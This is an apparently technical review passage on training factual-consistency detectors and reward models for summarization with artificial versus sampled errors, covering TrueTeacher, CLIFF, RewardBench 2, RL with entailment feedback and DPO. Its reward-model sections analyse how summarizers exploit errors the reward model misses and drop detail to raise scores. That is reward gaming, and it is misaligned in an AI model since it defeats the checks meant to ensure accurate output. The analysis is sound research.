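To compare TrueTeacher with older methods, Gekhman and colleagues trained T5-11B on 100,000 examples from each method. All the examples came from CNN/DailyMail articles, so the researchers treated the test summaries of XSum articles as a new domain. One of the older methods, FactEdit, hides phrases in a reference summary and replaces them with a model's less likely guesses. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve.

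| Data | CNN/DailyMail tests, with ANLI | XSum tests, with ANLI | XSum tests, without ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 81.1 | 85.0 | – |
| FactCC | 84.2 | 81.3 | 65.1 |
| DocNLI | 80.6 | 82.0 | 81.1 |
| FactEdit | 83.0 | 74.0 | 66.2 |
| Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 | 69.7 |
| TrueTeacher | 87.9 | 86.0 | 85.7 |

On the CNN/DailyMail tests, TrueTeacher and Falsesum were nearly tied. On the XSum tests, adding any of the four artificial datasets to ANLI made the detector worse, while adding TrueTeacher improved it by one point. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the older methods overfit to the documents they were built from, and they attribute TrueTeacher's robustness to its use of real summaries.

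However, XSum was not entirely new to TrueTeacher, because its summarizers had learned to write from XSum's reference summaries. Its training data therefore contained summaries in XSum's style, probably with XSum's typical errors, while the data for Falsesum and FactEdit contained only edited CNN/DailyMail references. A fairer test would train TrueTeacher's summarizers on CNN/DailyMail as well. Still, developers benefit from being able to choose the style of the training errors by choosing what the summarizers learn from.

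Collected summaries differ from Falsesum's edited ones in both their text and the source of their labels. Gekhman and colleagues separated these differences by changing one at a time. First, they kept Falsesum's summaries but had FLAN-PaLM relabel them. Then they kept TrueTeacher's summaries but randomly flipped some labels until they were about as accurate as they estimated Falsesum's to be (83.5%). All versions also used ANLI.

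| Summaries | Labels | T5-11B | T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsesum | Falsesum | 80.8 | 73.5 |
| Falsesum | FLAN-PaLM | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| TrueTeacher | FLAN-PaLM, some flipped | 85.5 | 79.1 |
| TrueTeacher | FLAN-PaLM | 86.4 | 81.9 |

For T5-11B, relabelling the artificial summaries closed 4.5 points of the 5.6-point gap between Falsesum and TrueTeacher. So a developer who already has artificial errors can get most of the benefit by relabelling them, without collecting new summaries. Changing only the summaries helped about as much, which suggests that text and labels matter equally.

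The experiment may understate the importance of labels, though, because random flips probably do less damage than Falsesum's wrong labels. Those come from harmless edits and faulty references, so they follow a pattern that a detector can learn.

### Other languages

Falsesum's phrase extraction relies on tools that exist mainly for widely used languages, while TrueTeacher only needs a summarizer and a labeller that can handle the target language. Gekhman and colleagues collected summaries of how-to guides in English, French, Spanish and German, and tested a detector in 45 languages.

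Training on inference examples alone gave an average of 73.3% across the languages. Adding 100,000 English summaries raised this to 75.7%, and adding the same number spread over the four languages raised it to 77.2%. The four-language data improved results in 35 of the 45 languages, most of which it didn't include. Each language had only 70 test examples, so the results for individual languages are unreliable. In Russian, for instance, the score fell from 88.8% to 81.2%.

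### Realistic text or reliable labels

Sampled errors have realistic text, unlike rule-based corruptions, but their labels are no more reliable than the judge that assigned them. The label on a rule-based corruption is nearly certain because the rule determines what is changed. *HAD* (2025), which presents detectors trained on artificial errors, describes this trade-off between realism and label certainty as persistent and hard to resolve. Natural errors are also costly to label, and their distribution is hard to control.

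The difficulty grows as summarizers improve. Suppose a summarizer writes 10,000 summaries, 500 of which contain errors, and a judge catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good summaries.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 500 summaries with errors | 400 | 100 |
| 9,500 good summaries | 475 | 9,025 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 |

Only 400 of the 875 flagged summaries contain errors, so over half of the negatives are mislabelled, compared with about 1% of the positives. This judge's balanced accuracy is 87.5%, better than the 85.1% that GPT-4o reached on RAGTruth's news summaries.

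In general, if e is the summarizer's error rate, r the share of errors the judge catches, and f the share of good summaries it wrongly flags, then

share of correct negatives = (e × r) / (e × r + (1 − e) × f)

When e is small, the result depends mostly on f. For 90% of the negatives to be correct in this example, the judge would have to flag fewer than 0.5% of the good summaries.

TrueTeacher's negatives were much more reliable than this. Ten researchers who worked on factuality checked 50 summaries with each label, and 49 of the 50 negatives contained an error, but so did 10 of the 50 positives. If these rates held across the dataset, FLAN-PaLM caught about 72% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the good summaries. If only 5% of summaries contained errors, about a quarter of those the same judge labeled negative would be error-free. This estimate is rough, because the false-alarm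 rate depends on a single mistake in 50 examples.

### Low-confidence summaries

A developer can also find likely errors without a judge. *CLIFF* reports that a summarizer tends to give a low probability to the names and numbers it gets wrong. In a sentence about a testimonial match for Manchester United's captain, BART named Manchester City as the opponent, which the article didn't support. It gave the first word of that name a probability of 0.10. It also added the captain's first name, Wayne, which was correct but not in the article, and gave that a probability of 0.92.

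The team therefore ran BART and PEGASUS, another summarizer, on their own training articles. They kept a summary as a negative if the summarizer gave any name or number in it a probability below a threshold, which they set using human error labels. The method checks only names and numbers, so it can't find errors such as a wrong verb or a missing referent. It can also miss a wrong name or number if the summarizer gave it a high probability.

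CLIFF uses these negatives to train summarizers by contrastive learning. The reference summary and a back-translated copy serve as correct summaries. The model represents each summary as a vector, a long list of numbers, and training pulls the vectors of correct summaries together while pushing those of bad summaries away. For a correct summary i and another correct summary j, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(i, j)) / sum over all k other than i of exp(sim(i, k)) ]

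where sim measures how similar two vectors are and k runs over the other correct summaries and all the negatives. The loss is low when i is much closer to j than to the negatives.

The next table gives QuestEval scores for summarizers trained with various negatives. Higher scores mean better support from the article.

| Negatives | BART, XSum | BART, CNN/DailyMail | PEGASUS, XSum | PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail |
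|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.09 | 50.94 | 32.50 | 50.21 |
| Summaries of other articles | 33.18 | 50.99 | 32.64 | 51.03 |
| FactCC edits | 33.15 | 51.02 | 32.96 | 51.00 |
| Same-type entity swaps | 33.30 | 51.05 | 33.09 | 51.16 |
| Low-confidence summaries | 33.35 | 51.05 | 33.21 | 50.85 |

Low-confidence summaries did best on XSum, but only slightly better than entity swaps. With PEGASUS on CNN/DailyMail, they did worse than all the other negatives. Combining them with entity swaps raised BART's CNN/DailyMail score to 51.32, so the two kinds of error may complement each other.

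Human judges saw a larger effect on XSum. When BART was trained with sampled errors as negatives, they found its summaries more factual than those from ordinary training in 31.3% of comparisons and less factual in 7.0%. When the negatives were summaries of other articles, the figures were 21.7% and 10.3%. On CNN/DailyMail, the two kinds of negatives worked equally well, even though a summary of an unrelated article is about the least realistic error possible. The judges didn't rate the version trained on entity swaps, so the evidence that sampled errors are better for this purpose than rule-based ones is weak.

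The training method mattered more than the choice of negatives. With the same low-confidence summaries as negatives, unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of every word in a negative, reduced BART's XSum score to 32.01, below ordinary training. This is probably because most words in a faulty summary are fine, and the method penalizes them too.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o mark the wrong words in language models' summaries and penalised only those words. This improved the scores of all four models they tested on chat summaries. But one of their measures also used GPT-4o, so it may have given higher scores to summaries that avoided what GPT-4o marks as wrong. The summaries also scored better on AlignScore, a separate detector.

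Sampled summaries can also form preference pairs, in which a summarizer learns to favour the better of two of its own outputs.

### Improving the labels

One remedy for wrong labels is to keep only the summaries on which two judges agree. If a second judge in the example with 10,000 summaries were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, both would flag 320 of the real errors and about 24 good summaries, so 93% of the negatives would be labeled correctly. But language models often find the same sentences difficult. If the second judge repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, only 57% of the negatives would be labeled correctly.

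*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses judges from three model families and measures how much they agree. Using different families should reduce shared mistakes, but judges can agree and still be wrong, so comparing them with a person gives a better idea of their accuracy. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compares language-model judges with one annotator on 492 summary sentences. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%.

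Agreement filters also remove difficult examples. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a large model label claims from existing training data and dropped every example where its label differed from the original. They recognised that this could leave too many easy examples, so they grouped the data by similarity and took a typical example from each group. They kept a new example only if showing it to the detector made the correct answers more likely for at least half of these typical examples.

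Gekhman and colleagues had less success with filtering. Whenever FLAN-PaLM labelled a summary as supported, they prompted it again to check whether it was sure, and discarded the summary if the answer was no. This removed 15% of the data and raised label accuracy by about 5%, but the detector trained on the filtered data scored 86.0%, against 86.4% without the filter. They suggest that the labels were already good enough and that the detector could tolerate some noise. The filter may also have removed the most instructive examples.

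The safest remedy is to have people check the flagged summaries. Crowd workers hired by Kryściński and colleagues needed an average of 225 seconds per sentence. If each summary takes as long, checking the 875 flagged ones takes about 55 hours, compared with 625 hours for all 10,000. Checking yields 400 reliable negatives but can't recover the 100 errors that the judge missed. The checkers also need expertise. Gekhman and colleagues first tried crowd workers without it and got ratings of extremely low quality.

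### Weaker summarizers

Another way to get more correct negatives is to use a summarizer that makes more errors. Huang and colleagues collected 111,897 training summaries from four language models. GPT-4o found errors in 64% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries by Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and in 17% of those by the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Huang and colleagues do not settle how reliable GPT-4o's labels are.

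Weaker summarizers move much of the label noise from the negatives to the positives. If 64% of the summaries truly had errors, the judge in the invented example would flag 5,120 real errors and only 180 good summaries, so 97% of the negatives would be right. But it would also label 1,280 summaries with errors as supported, so 27% of the positives would be wrong. TrueTeacher had a milder form of this problem, with errors in 10 of the 50 positives that the researchers checked.

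Taking the negatives from weak summarizers and the positives from strong ones would avoid this, but the detector could then learn to recognise the writer instead of the errors. TrueTeacher's data is already partly split this way. T5-small and T5-base wrote about 65% of its negatives but only 27% of its positives.

Weaker models also make different errors. When Llama-3.2-1B's chat summaries contained errors, 43% of their words and word parts were wrong, compared with 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. A detector can more easily find an error that takes up nearly half the summary.

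The kind of error may also differ between weak and strong models. *HALoGEN* (2025) reports on 100 unsupported statements from summaries by capable language models. Only 17 were extrinsic, and 11 of these came from one of the smaller models, OLMo-7B. The numbers are small, but they suggest that negatives collected from weak models would contain a larger share of invented facts than the errors of strong ones. The errors would be real but in the wrong proportions, a problem similar to training a detector on XSum labels and using it on CNN/DailyMail.

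### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic errors

Belikova and Rykov divide test data by how the errors arise, and the same division works for training data. Natural errors occur while a model does its intended task, and people find them afterwards. Semi-natural errors are also a model's own mistakes, but researchers arrange or select the conditions to make them more likely. Someone creates synthetic errors directly, by editing a text or asking a model to write something false.

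| Example | How the errors arise | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Language models answer or summarize from a source they can read | Natural |
| TrueTeacher | Summarizers of several sizes summarize whole articles | Natural, but the weakest models make errors more likely |
| PsiloQA | Language models answer questions without the relevant passage | Semi-natural |
| MFMA | A summarizer fills gaps while part of the article is hidden | Closest to semi-natural |
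| FactCC | A program edits a correct sentence | Synthetic |

Belikova and Rykov classify RAGTruth and PsiloQA themselves, and the other entries follow from their definitions. The boundaries are not sharp. For example, a summarizer can make its own mistake in text that a person began. This happens in one of CLIFF's other methods, where the summarizer reads the whole article but has to continue from the opening words of the human-written summary. A program keeps the result if it contains a new name.

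PsiloQA illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of collecting errors from models that can't see the source. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. Then 24 language models answered the questions without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o marked the wrong words by comparing each answer with the passage and the correct answer. Nearly four in five answers contained an error. The labelling cost about $535, while Rykov and colleagues estimate that human labels for the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost roughly $3,000.

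GPT-4o has the correct answer, which makes its task easier than judging a summary. On 100 English answers, its markings overlapped with the combined markings of three annotators by 71.0%, compared with an average overlap of 76.8% between the annotators themselves. Overlap is the number of characters both marked divided by the number either marked.

Rykov and colleagues called these errors natural because nobody had inserted them. Belikova and Rykov, who both worked on PsiloQA, later classified them as semi-natural and warned that such data overrepresents the errors that its conditions provoke. According to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), 53% of the tokens in PsiloQA's English part are wrong, compared with 5.6% in the natural dataset RAGTruth.

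RAGTruth's natural errors are also training data for detectors such as *LettuceDetect* (2025), which marks the individual words a source doesn't support. To compare the two kinds of data, Rykov and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on RAGTruth's question-answering examples and another on PsiloQA's English examples, then tested both on three other datasets. They measured average precision, which is high when a detector ranks erroneous characters above correct ones.

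| Test | Trained on RAGTruth | Trained on PsiloQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM (English) | 46.5 | 70.2 |
| HalluEntity | 40.9 | 56.3 |
| FAVA-Bench | 18.6 | 23.1 |

The version trained on provoked errors did better on all three. Rykov and colleagues say this may be because PsiloQA is larger, with nearly 23,000 English examples against about 5,000 for RAGTruth. The tests also suited it, since PsiloQA's answers came from the same models as Mu-SHROOM's, and HalluEntity consists of biographies that ChatGPT wrote about well-known people. These results don't show that a detector trained on errors of memory would find the mistakes a summarizer makes when it is given the article.

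## What happens when a reward model learns from artificial errors?

A missed error can do more harm when a reward model misses it than when a detector does. A detector's miss leaves an existing faulty summary uncorrected, but a reward model's scores determine which drafts a system keeps or what a summarizer learns to write. Even if the reward model misses only a small fraction of errors, those errors can end up in a large fraction of the final summaries.

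### The pairwise loss

Detectors usually learn from single labelled summaries, but most reward models learn from pairs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for the reward models behind chat assistants, describe the standard method. Each pair has a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. For summaries, let r(d, s) be the score of summary s for document d. The loss for one pair is

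−log sigmoid( r(d, s_good) − r(d, s_bad) )

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The sigmoid turns the difference between the scores into a probability that s_good is the better summary. If the scores are equal, this probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If s_good scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

The loss depends only on the difference between two summaries' scores. Adding five points to the score of every summary of a document would leave the loss unchanged, so this training doesn't give the model a threshold for deciding whether a single summary is supported.

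Suppose that s_bad is an edited copy of s_good. One summary of the bridge article says Adler's team found 14 cracks, and the other says six. If the score were a simple sum of points for different features, everything the two summaries share would cancel out in the subtraction, including length, style and the engineer's name. The model could lower the loss only by giving fewer points to the wrong number. A neural network isn't a simple sum, but training similarly makes it sensitive to the kinds of words that the program edits.

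The cancellation has one advantage. If the reference summary also gives an invented age for the bridge, both versions contain it, so the pair doesn't teach the model to accept the age. A detector trained on separately labelled summaries can learn to accept it.

But the model doesn't learn to reject the invented age either, nor a pronoun without its referent, a reversed cause or any other error that no edit produces. The loss doesn't directly train the model to penalise such errors, though it may still do so because of what it learned in earlier training, or because checking numbers has made it better at checking other things.

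Sensitivity to single words is still worth having. Reward models often lack it, and training on minimal pairs addresses that weakness directly. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives three answers about Schrödinger's cat, with their scores from an existing reward model. The correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made it wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause to the wrong answer raised the score to 4.66. By the formula above, the model gave the correct answer a 50.2% chance of being better than the short wrong answer and a 45.5% chance against the long one.

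### Choosing the best of 16 drafts

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The summarizer writes N summaries of the same document, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

Suppose 60% of a hypothetical summarizer's drafts contain no factual errors, 25% contain an error that the reward model catches, and 15% contain an error that it misses. Training the reward model on artificial errors can increase that 15% if the training data leaves out some categories of error and includes only easy examples of others. The summarizer writes 16 drafts of each summary, and the reward model gives a low score to every draft in which it catches an error.

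If drafts with missed errors score the same as clean ones, the system in effect picks at random from these two groups. The chance that the chosen summary is wrong is then 15 / (60 + 15), or 20%. If missed errors score even slightly higher than clean drafts, the system picks a faulty draft whenever there is at least one among the 16. The chance of this is

1 − 0.85^16 ≈ 0.93

The following table gives the percentage of chosen summaries that contain an error for different numbers of drafts.

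| Drafts | Missed errors score slightly lower than clean drafts | The same | Slightly higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 20.3 | 48.2 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 20.0 | 72.8 |
| 16 | Almost 0 | 20.0 | 92.6 |

In the last column, a second draft helps because the reward model is less likely to catch an error in every draft. As the number of drafts grows, the system increasingly often picks one with an error the reward model misses, and with 16 drafts it does much worse than it would with no reward model.

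A detector that misses the same errors is less risky. If it only rejects the 25% of drafts in which it catches errors, 20% of the remaining summaries are wrong, whatever their exact scores.

The example assumes that drafts are independent and that all clean drafts have the same score. Real scores overlap, so the result would usually lie between the columns. Drafts of one document also tend to repeat the same mistake, and if all 16 contain it, the chosen draft will contain it whichever one is picked.

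A reward model might score a draft with an error it misses higher than a draft with no errors. If it is trained on edited article sentences, it may learn the same shortcut as a detector, favouring copied wording, and score the goldfish summary higher than a correct paraphrase. Extra detail can also raise a score, as it did in the answer about Schrödinger's cat.

### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the summarizer. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) applied it to summarizers trained on XSum. The reward model was an 11-billion-parameter classifier trained on ANLI, the collection of human-written inference examples. The experiment therefore doesn't test artificial errors, but people did check which errors remained after training.

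For a complete summary, the reward they used adds up to

(1 − α) × log P(supported | d, s) + α × log [ π₀(s | d) / π(s | d) ]

P is the classifier's probability that the document supports the summary. π₀ is the probability that the original summarizer assigns to the summary, and π is the probability that the summarizer in training assigns to it. The second term keeps the summarizer in training close to the original, so that it doesn't lose its ability to summarize. The term's weight, α, was 0.1 or 0.2.

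The formula implies what perfect training would produce. The reward is highest on average when

π(s | d) is proportional to π₀(s | d) × P(supported | d, s)^((1 − α)/α)

The exponent is 4 when α is 0.2 and 9 when α is 0.1. Suppose clean drafts in the invented example have a P of 0.90, caught errors 0.10 and missed errors 0.95. Caught errors nearly disappear at either setting, while missed errors rise from 15% of summaries to 24% when α is 0.2 and 29% when it is 0.1. If α were 0.01, they would make up 98%. Light training against this reward model therefore reduces the total share of faulty summaries from its initial 40%, but heavy training raises it far above that.

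The next table compares ordinary training, training only on reference summaries that the classifier approved, and the two versions trained by reinforcement learning. The first two columns show percentages of summaries.

| Training | Approved by the classifier | Approved by people | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 27.3 | 21.7 |
| Approved references only | 74.5 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
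| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 39.0 | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 56.6 | 17.7 |

Three people judged each summary and had to reject it for even a slight deviation from the article. By this strict standard, reinforcement learning doubled the share of supported summaries, even though the classifier missed many errors.

The human and automatic figures together give a rough estimate of the missed errors. If people approved only summaries that the classifier also approved, the share of summaries with a missed error went from 36.6% before training to 38.1% after, while the share with a caught error fell from 36.1% to 5.3%. The estimate is rough because the classifier checked the whole test set, while people checked summaries of 100 articles. Training seems to have removed most of the errors the classifier could find and left about as many of the others as before.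 This is better than the invented example, in which missed errors replace some of the caught ones.

Roit and colleagues examined the 39 summaries from the α = 0.1 version that most judges had rejected. In 28 of them, the error was a small addition, such as a name, number, place or role that wasn't in the article. For example, an article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. He had been an ambassador, which the classifier may have learned in training. The classifier accepted most of these 28 summaries. The researchers conclude that their method can't correct errors that the reward model can't detect.

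A reward model trained on FactCC pairs would get no direct practice at catching such extrinsic errors.

One remedy is to update the reward model during training. Roit and colleagues describe an earlier method (Stiennon and others, 2020) in which people repeatedly compared new summaries from the current summarizer, and the reward model learned from these comparisons. This can reveal errors that become common only because the reward model misses them. A fixed set of artificial errors can't adapt this way, although a developer could write new edits after reading the summarizer's output.

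### Supported but less useful summaries

Summarizers can also avoid errors by saying less. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose classifier verdict had changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27, the summarizer had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had used a vaguer description. For example, it replaced "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. A small summarizer with 220 million parameters went much further and cut its summaries to about half the length of the references.

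Training on edited pairs doesn't teach a reward model what a summary should include, because the good and bad versions usually cover the same topics at the same length. The developer has to reward good choice of content separately.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, measured the side effects of rewarding precision alone. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long answers to factual questions. A program split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. If F of the T claims were correct, the full reward was

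F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. Setting λ or μ to zero removes the corresponding term. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose an answer over the original model's.

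| Reward | Precision (%) | Correct claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers more accurate but less helpful. The model made more correct claims in this comparison, but the facts it added were less relevant to the question. Chen and colleagues warn that such a reward can also lead to short answers with little detail. Rewarding detail as well as precision made the relevance problem worse. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about him, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

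Adding the relevance term solved most of the problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points. Some doubt remains about the measurements because no human checked the answers.

These were answers from a model's own knowledge, and a summarizer has less freedom to change the subject. It could still fill a summary with minor details that are easy to copy correctly, but the large summarizer that Roit and colleagues trained didn't do this. Their judges said 78.0% of its summaries captured what was important, compared with 61.6% after ordinary training. The term that kept it close to the original summarizer probably helped.

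### Induced errors are easier for reward models

*RewardBench 2* directly compares natural and induced errors. In its factuality test, a reward model scores four answers to a question, only one of which is accurate, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Some of the wrong answers came from language models answering normally, and others came from models that were also told to make subtle factual errors.

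GPT-4o labelled the answers as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then chose the most accurate of the four answers to each question. The team dropped the questions on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total.

Malik and colleagues built the test with natural errors only, with induced errors only and with both. The version with only natural errors was the hardest for reward models, which suggests that they are good at noticing errors that a model makes on request. The paper gives no scores for the three versions, so the size of the difference is unknown. Natural errors alone would have left too few questions, so the final test combines 213 natural and 269 induced cases. (These add up to 482, although the paper lists 475 questions in this part of the benchmark.)

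Wrong labels could explain some of the difference. Natural answers are labeled inaccurate only because language models judged them so, while induced errors were also written in response to an instruction to make an error. If correct answers were mislabeled more often among the natural errors than among the induced ones, a good reward model would lose points for ranking those answers highly.

The questions also concern knowledge of the world, with no document to check the answers against. Most of the tested reward models had learned from general preferences between chat answers. The result is therefore evidence that induced errors are easier to spot, as in the caption experiment, but it doesn't measure what happens to a reward model that learns from them.

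Induced errors can still be difficult for reward models to detect. For the chat questions in *RM-Bench*, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own answers, and people checked that it had succeeded. The benchmark also covers mathematics, code and safety. Across all four subjects, one of the best reward models of 2024 scored the right answer higher 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the wrong answer was longer or better formatted, leading models could do worse than guessing.

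### Training a summarizer on injected errors

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a summarizer on pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same pairwise loss, but replaces the score r(d, s) with

β × log [ π(s | d) / π₀(s | d) ]

where β is a constant. A summary's score is thus higher the more probable it has become since training began. The summarizer lowers the loss by making the good summary more probable relative to the bad one.

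With an edited copy, much of this cancels exactly, because a language model writes from left to right and every word before the first edit has the same probability in both versions. Only the edited word and the words after it affect the loss. In the bridge example, the summarizer learns from the pair to prefer "14" to "6" after "her team had found", but learns nothing about how to begin the sentence.

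*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) used DPO with errors injected into reference summaries. In the first step, a language model replaced names and other entities with false ones. The second step paraphrased parts of the summary and added unsupported information, either in one sentence (mild) or in at least half of the text (heavy). The table shows an automatic faithfulness score for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, after training on different mixtures.

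| Injected errors | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Entity replacements | 0.71 |
| Entity replacements and heavy additions | 0.71 |
| Entity replacements and mild additions | 0.77 |
| All three | 0.74 |

Entity replacements alone didn't help and may have done slight harm. Adding mild unsupported statements gave the best result, but adding heavy ones removed most or all of the gain. Lakara and colleagues argue that if a bad summary differs too much from the good one, the summarizer learns to imitate the good one's style instead of its accuracy. This agrees with the analysis of the loss, because a change of style no longer cancels out.

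The gain also shrank as the models grew. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DPO raised the score from 0.73 to 0.77 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 0.84 to 0.86 for the 1.5-billion one. Scores for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models stayed at 0.93 and 0.96. These larger models may have rarely made the errors that were injected, but their scores were also near the top of the scale, which left little room to show improvement. Differences of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. The experiment also didn't include a version trained on sampled errors.

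### Pairs from the summarizer's own drafts

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, also used DPO, but took both summaries in each pair from the summarizer. One was the top result of beam search, which develops several likely versions of a text at once. The other was either beam search's second result or the output of greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at every step. The two summaries often differ in only a few words.

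The team then used two lightweight metrics to pick the better draft in each pair: SummaC-Conv and SBERTScore, which compares the meanings of sentences. It discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs on which the metrics disagreed.

BART's average AlignScore on XSum rose from 61.9 to 86.6, as measured by a detector that wasn't used to choose the pairs. Without the agreement filter, it reached only 78.5, although the filter didn't help in every experiment. Newer models started from higher scores and gained less. LLaMA-3.2-3B rose from 86.1 to 88.7, and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 82.5 to 83.2.

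The researchers also varied how similar the two drafts were. They compared their labels with those of an older method that always prefers the beam-search draft because such drafts are more accurate on average. The table gives BART's AlignScore on XSum.

| Draft paired with the top beam-search result | Similarity (%) | Beam search always preferred | Two metrics agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second beam-search result | 94.0 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
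| Greedy decoding | 82.6 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Random sampling | 34.9 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

Similar drafts worked best with the better labels but were useless or harmful with the cruder ones. The cruder labels probably failed on similar drafts because the beam-search draft is often not the more accurate of two near-copies. Summarizers can evidently produce near-identical pairs, as editing rules do, but whether those pairs help depends on how good the labels are.

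Artificial errors had some influence on these pairs too, because the last layer of SummaC-Conv, which helped decide which drafts counted as better, learned from FactCC examples. Ye and colleagues also evaluated the summaries with FactCC, which learned from artificial errors as well, so its higher scores are weak evidence of improvement. Both metrics can give a higher score to a draft with an error that neither detects, and DPO will then make that error more likely.

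ChatGPT compared the overall quality of the summaries with that of summaries from before the training, and preferred the earlier ones in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Its reasons suggest that it preferred them for their greater detail, some of which the new summarizers had left out to avoid errors. No people rated the summaries.

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) makes similar pairs in the opposite direction from FactCC, starting with a real faulty summary and producing an artificial correction. A detector checks a model's summary of a patient's hospital stay. If the summary includes "leg ultrasound negative" but the record mentions no such test, the detector flags the statement and the model revises it. This repeats until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches a limit. The summarizer then learns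 to prefer faithful versions. An error that the detector misses will usually remain in both versions, so the summarizer learns nothing about it.

Before these studies, imperfect feedback had already improved summarizers. In *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained summarizers on scores from factuality metrics and reported that people found the resulting summaries more factual.

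### A missing experiment

Apparently no published experiment has trained one reward model on artificial negatives and another on sampled ones, then trained the same summarizer against each. Huang and colleagues argue that synthetic negatives fail to capture the errors of language models, so they labeled real summaries instead. But for this they cite Goyal and Durrett, who mainly tested detectors. *CLIFF* compared several kinds of negatives for training a summarizer, but did not use a reward model.

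Roit and colleagues provide another indirect comparison. People approved 38.3% of the summaries from their small reinforcement-learning model and 28.3% of those from *CLIFF*, which was trained on heuristically made negatives. The two systems differ in training method as well as training data, so the negatives may explain little of the gap.

Testing the two reward models on a fixed set of labelled summaries would take less computation, but it might not predict their effect on a summarizer. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of their choices. But when the researchers used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, suitable models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave similar results. Some models with high scores did much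 worse because they had been built from a different language model than the one being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts.

A fair experiment would therefore need to train the summarizer. Both reward models should start from the same language model, and their training sets should cover the same documents, with the same number of pairs and equally accurate labels. Each reward model should then be used to select from 2, 4, 8 and 16 drafts, and to train the summarizer with several values of α, because a missed error may do harm only under strong optimisation. People would need to label the resulting summaries by error category, since an automatic metric could miss the same errors as the reward models.

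## When do artificial errors still work, and how can a training set be checked?

Even a developer who could afford unlimited annotation would have reasons to make some errors artificially. Whoever inserts an error knows which words are wrong, while people who look for errors in finished text often disagree about where one begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov measured this disagreement on Mu-SHROOM, where several people had marked the errors in the same language-model answers. They scored each person's marks against the majority of the others, and the average F1 was 0.65 for characters but only 0.29 for exact passages.

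An edited copy also has nearly the same length, style and topic as the original, so a detector trained on minimal pairs can't rely on recognising the weak summarizers that write most sampled errors. Pairs are also useful for testing. If a patient's record gives a dose of 5 mg and a detector gives "5 mg daily" and "50 mg daily" the same score, it has failed on doses, even if its average score is good.

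The case for artificial errors is probably strongest when real errors are rare but serious. Suppose one in 2,000 summaries of hospital records gives a wrong dose. To collect 200 such errors, annotators would have to read about 400,000 summaries. At 225 seconds each, the time crowd workers needed for a single news sentence, this would take 25,000 hours. A program can generate 200 wrong doses in seconds, and they may be fairly realistic. A summarizer that mixes up two medicines in a list gives one of them the other's dose, and a number swap produces the same error.

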